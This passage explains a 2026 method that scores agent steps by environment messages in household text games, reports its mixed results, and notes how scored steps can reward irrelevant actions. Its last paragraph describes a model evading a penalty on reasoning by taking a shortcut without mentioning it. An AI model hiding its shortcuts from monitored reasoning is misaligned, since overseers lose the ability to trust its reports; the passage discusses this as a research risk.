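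*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scores steps using the messages in a text game about household tasks. A message beginning "You open" scores +1, and "Nothing happens" scores −1. An agent looking for a mug can therefore get +1 for opening an irrelevant drawer. The damage is limited because the score only changes the weight of the return that the step would have received anyway. Opening the drawer gets no credit if the attempt fails and the return is 0, but if the attempt succeeds, it gets more credit than a useful step with a neutral message.

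The results were mixed. With a small model, the method succeeded in 95.3% of household tasks, versus 92.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison, but in 75.9% of online shopping tasks, versus 78.7%.

Scoring what a model writes about its actions is also risky, because the model can improve its score by changing what it writes without changing how it acts. For example, if training penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.
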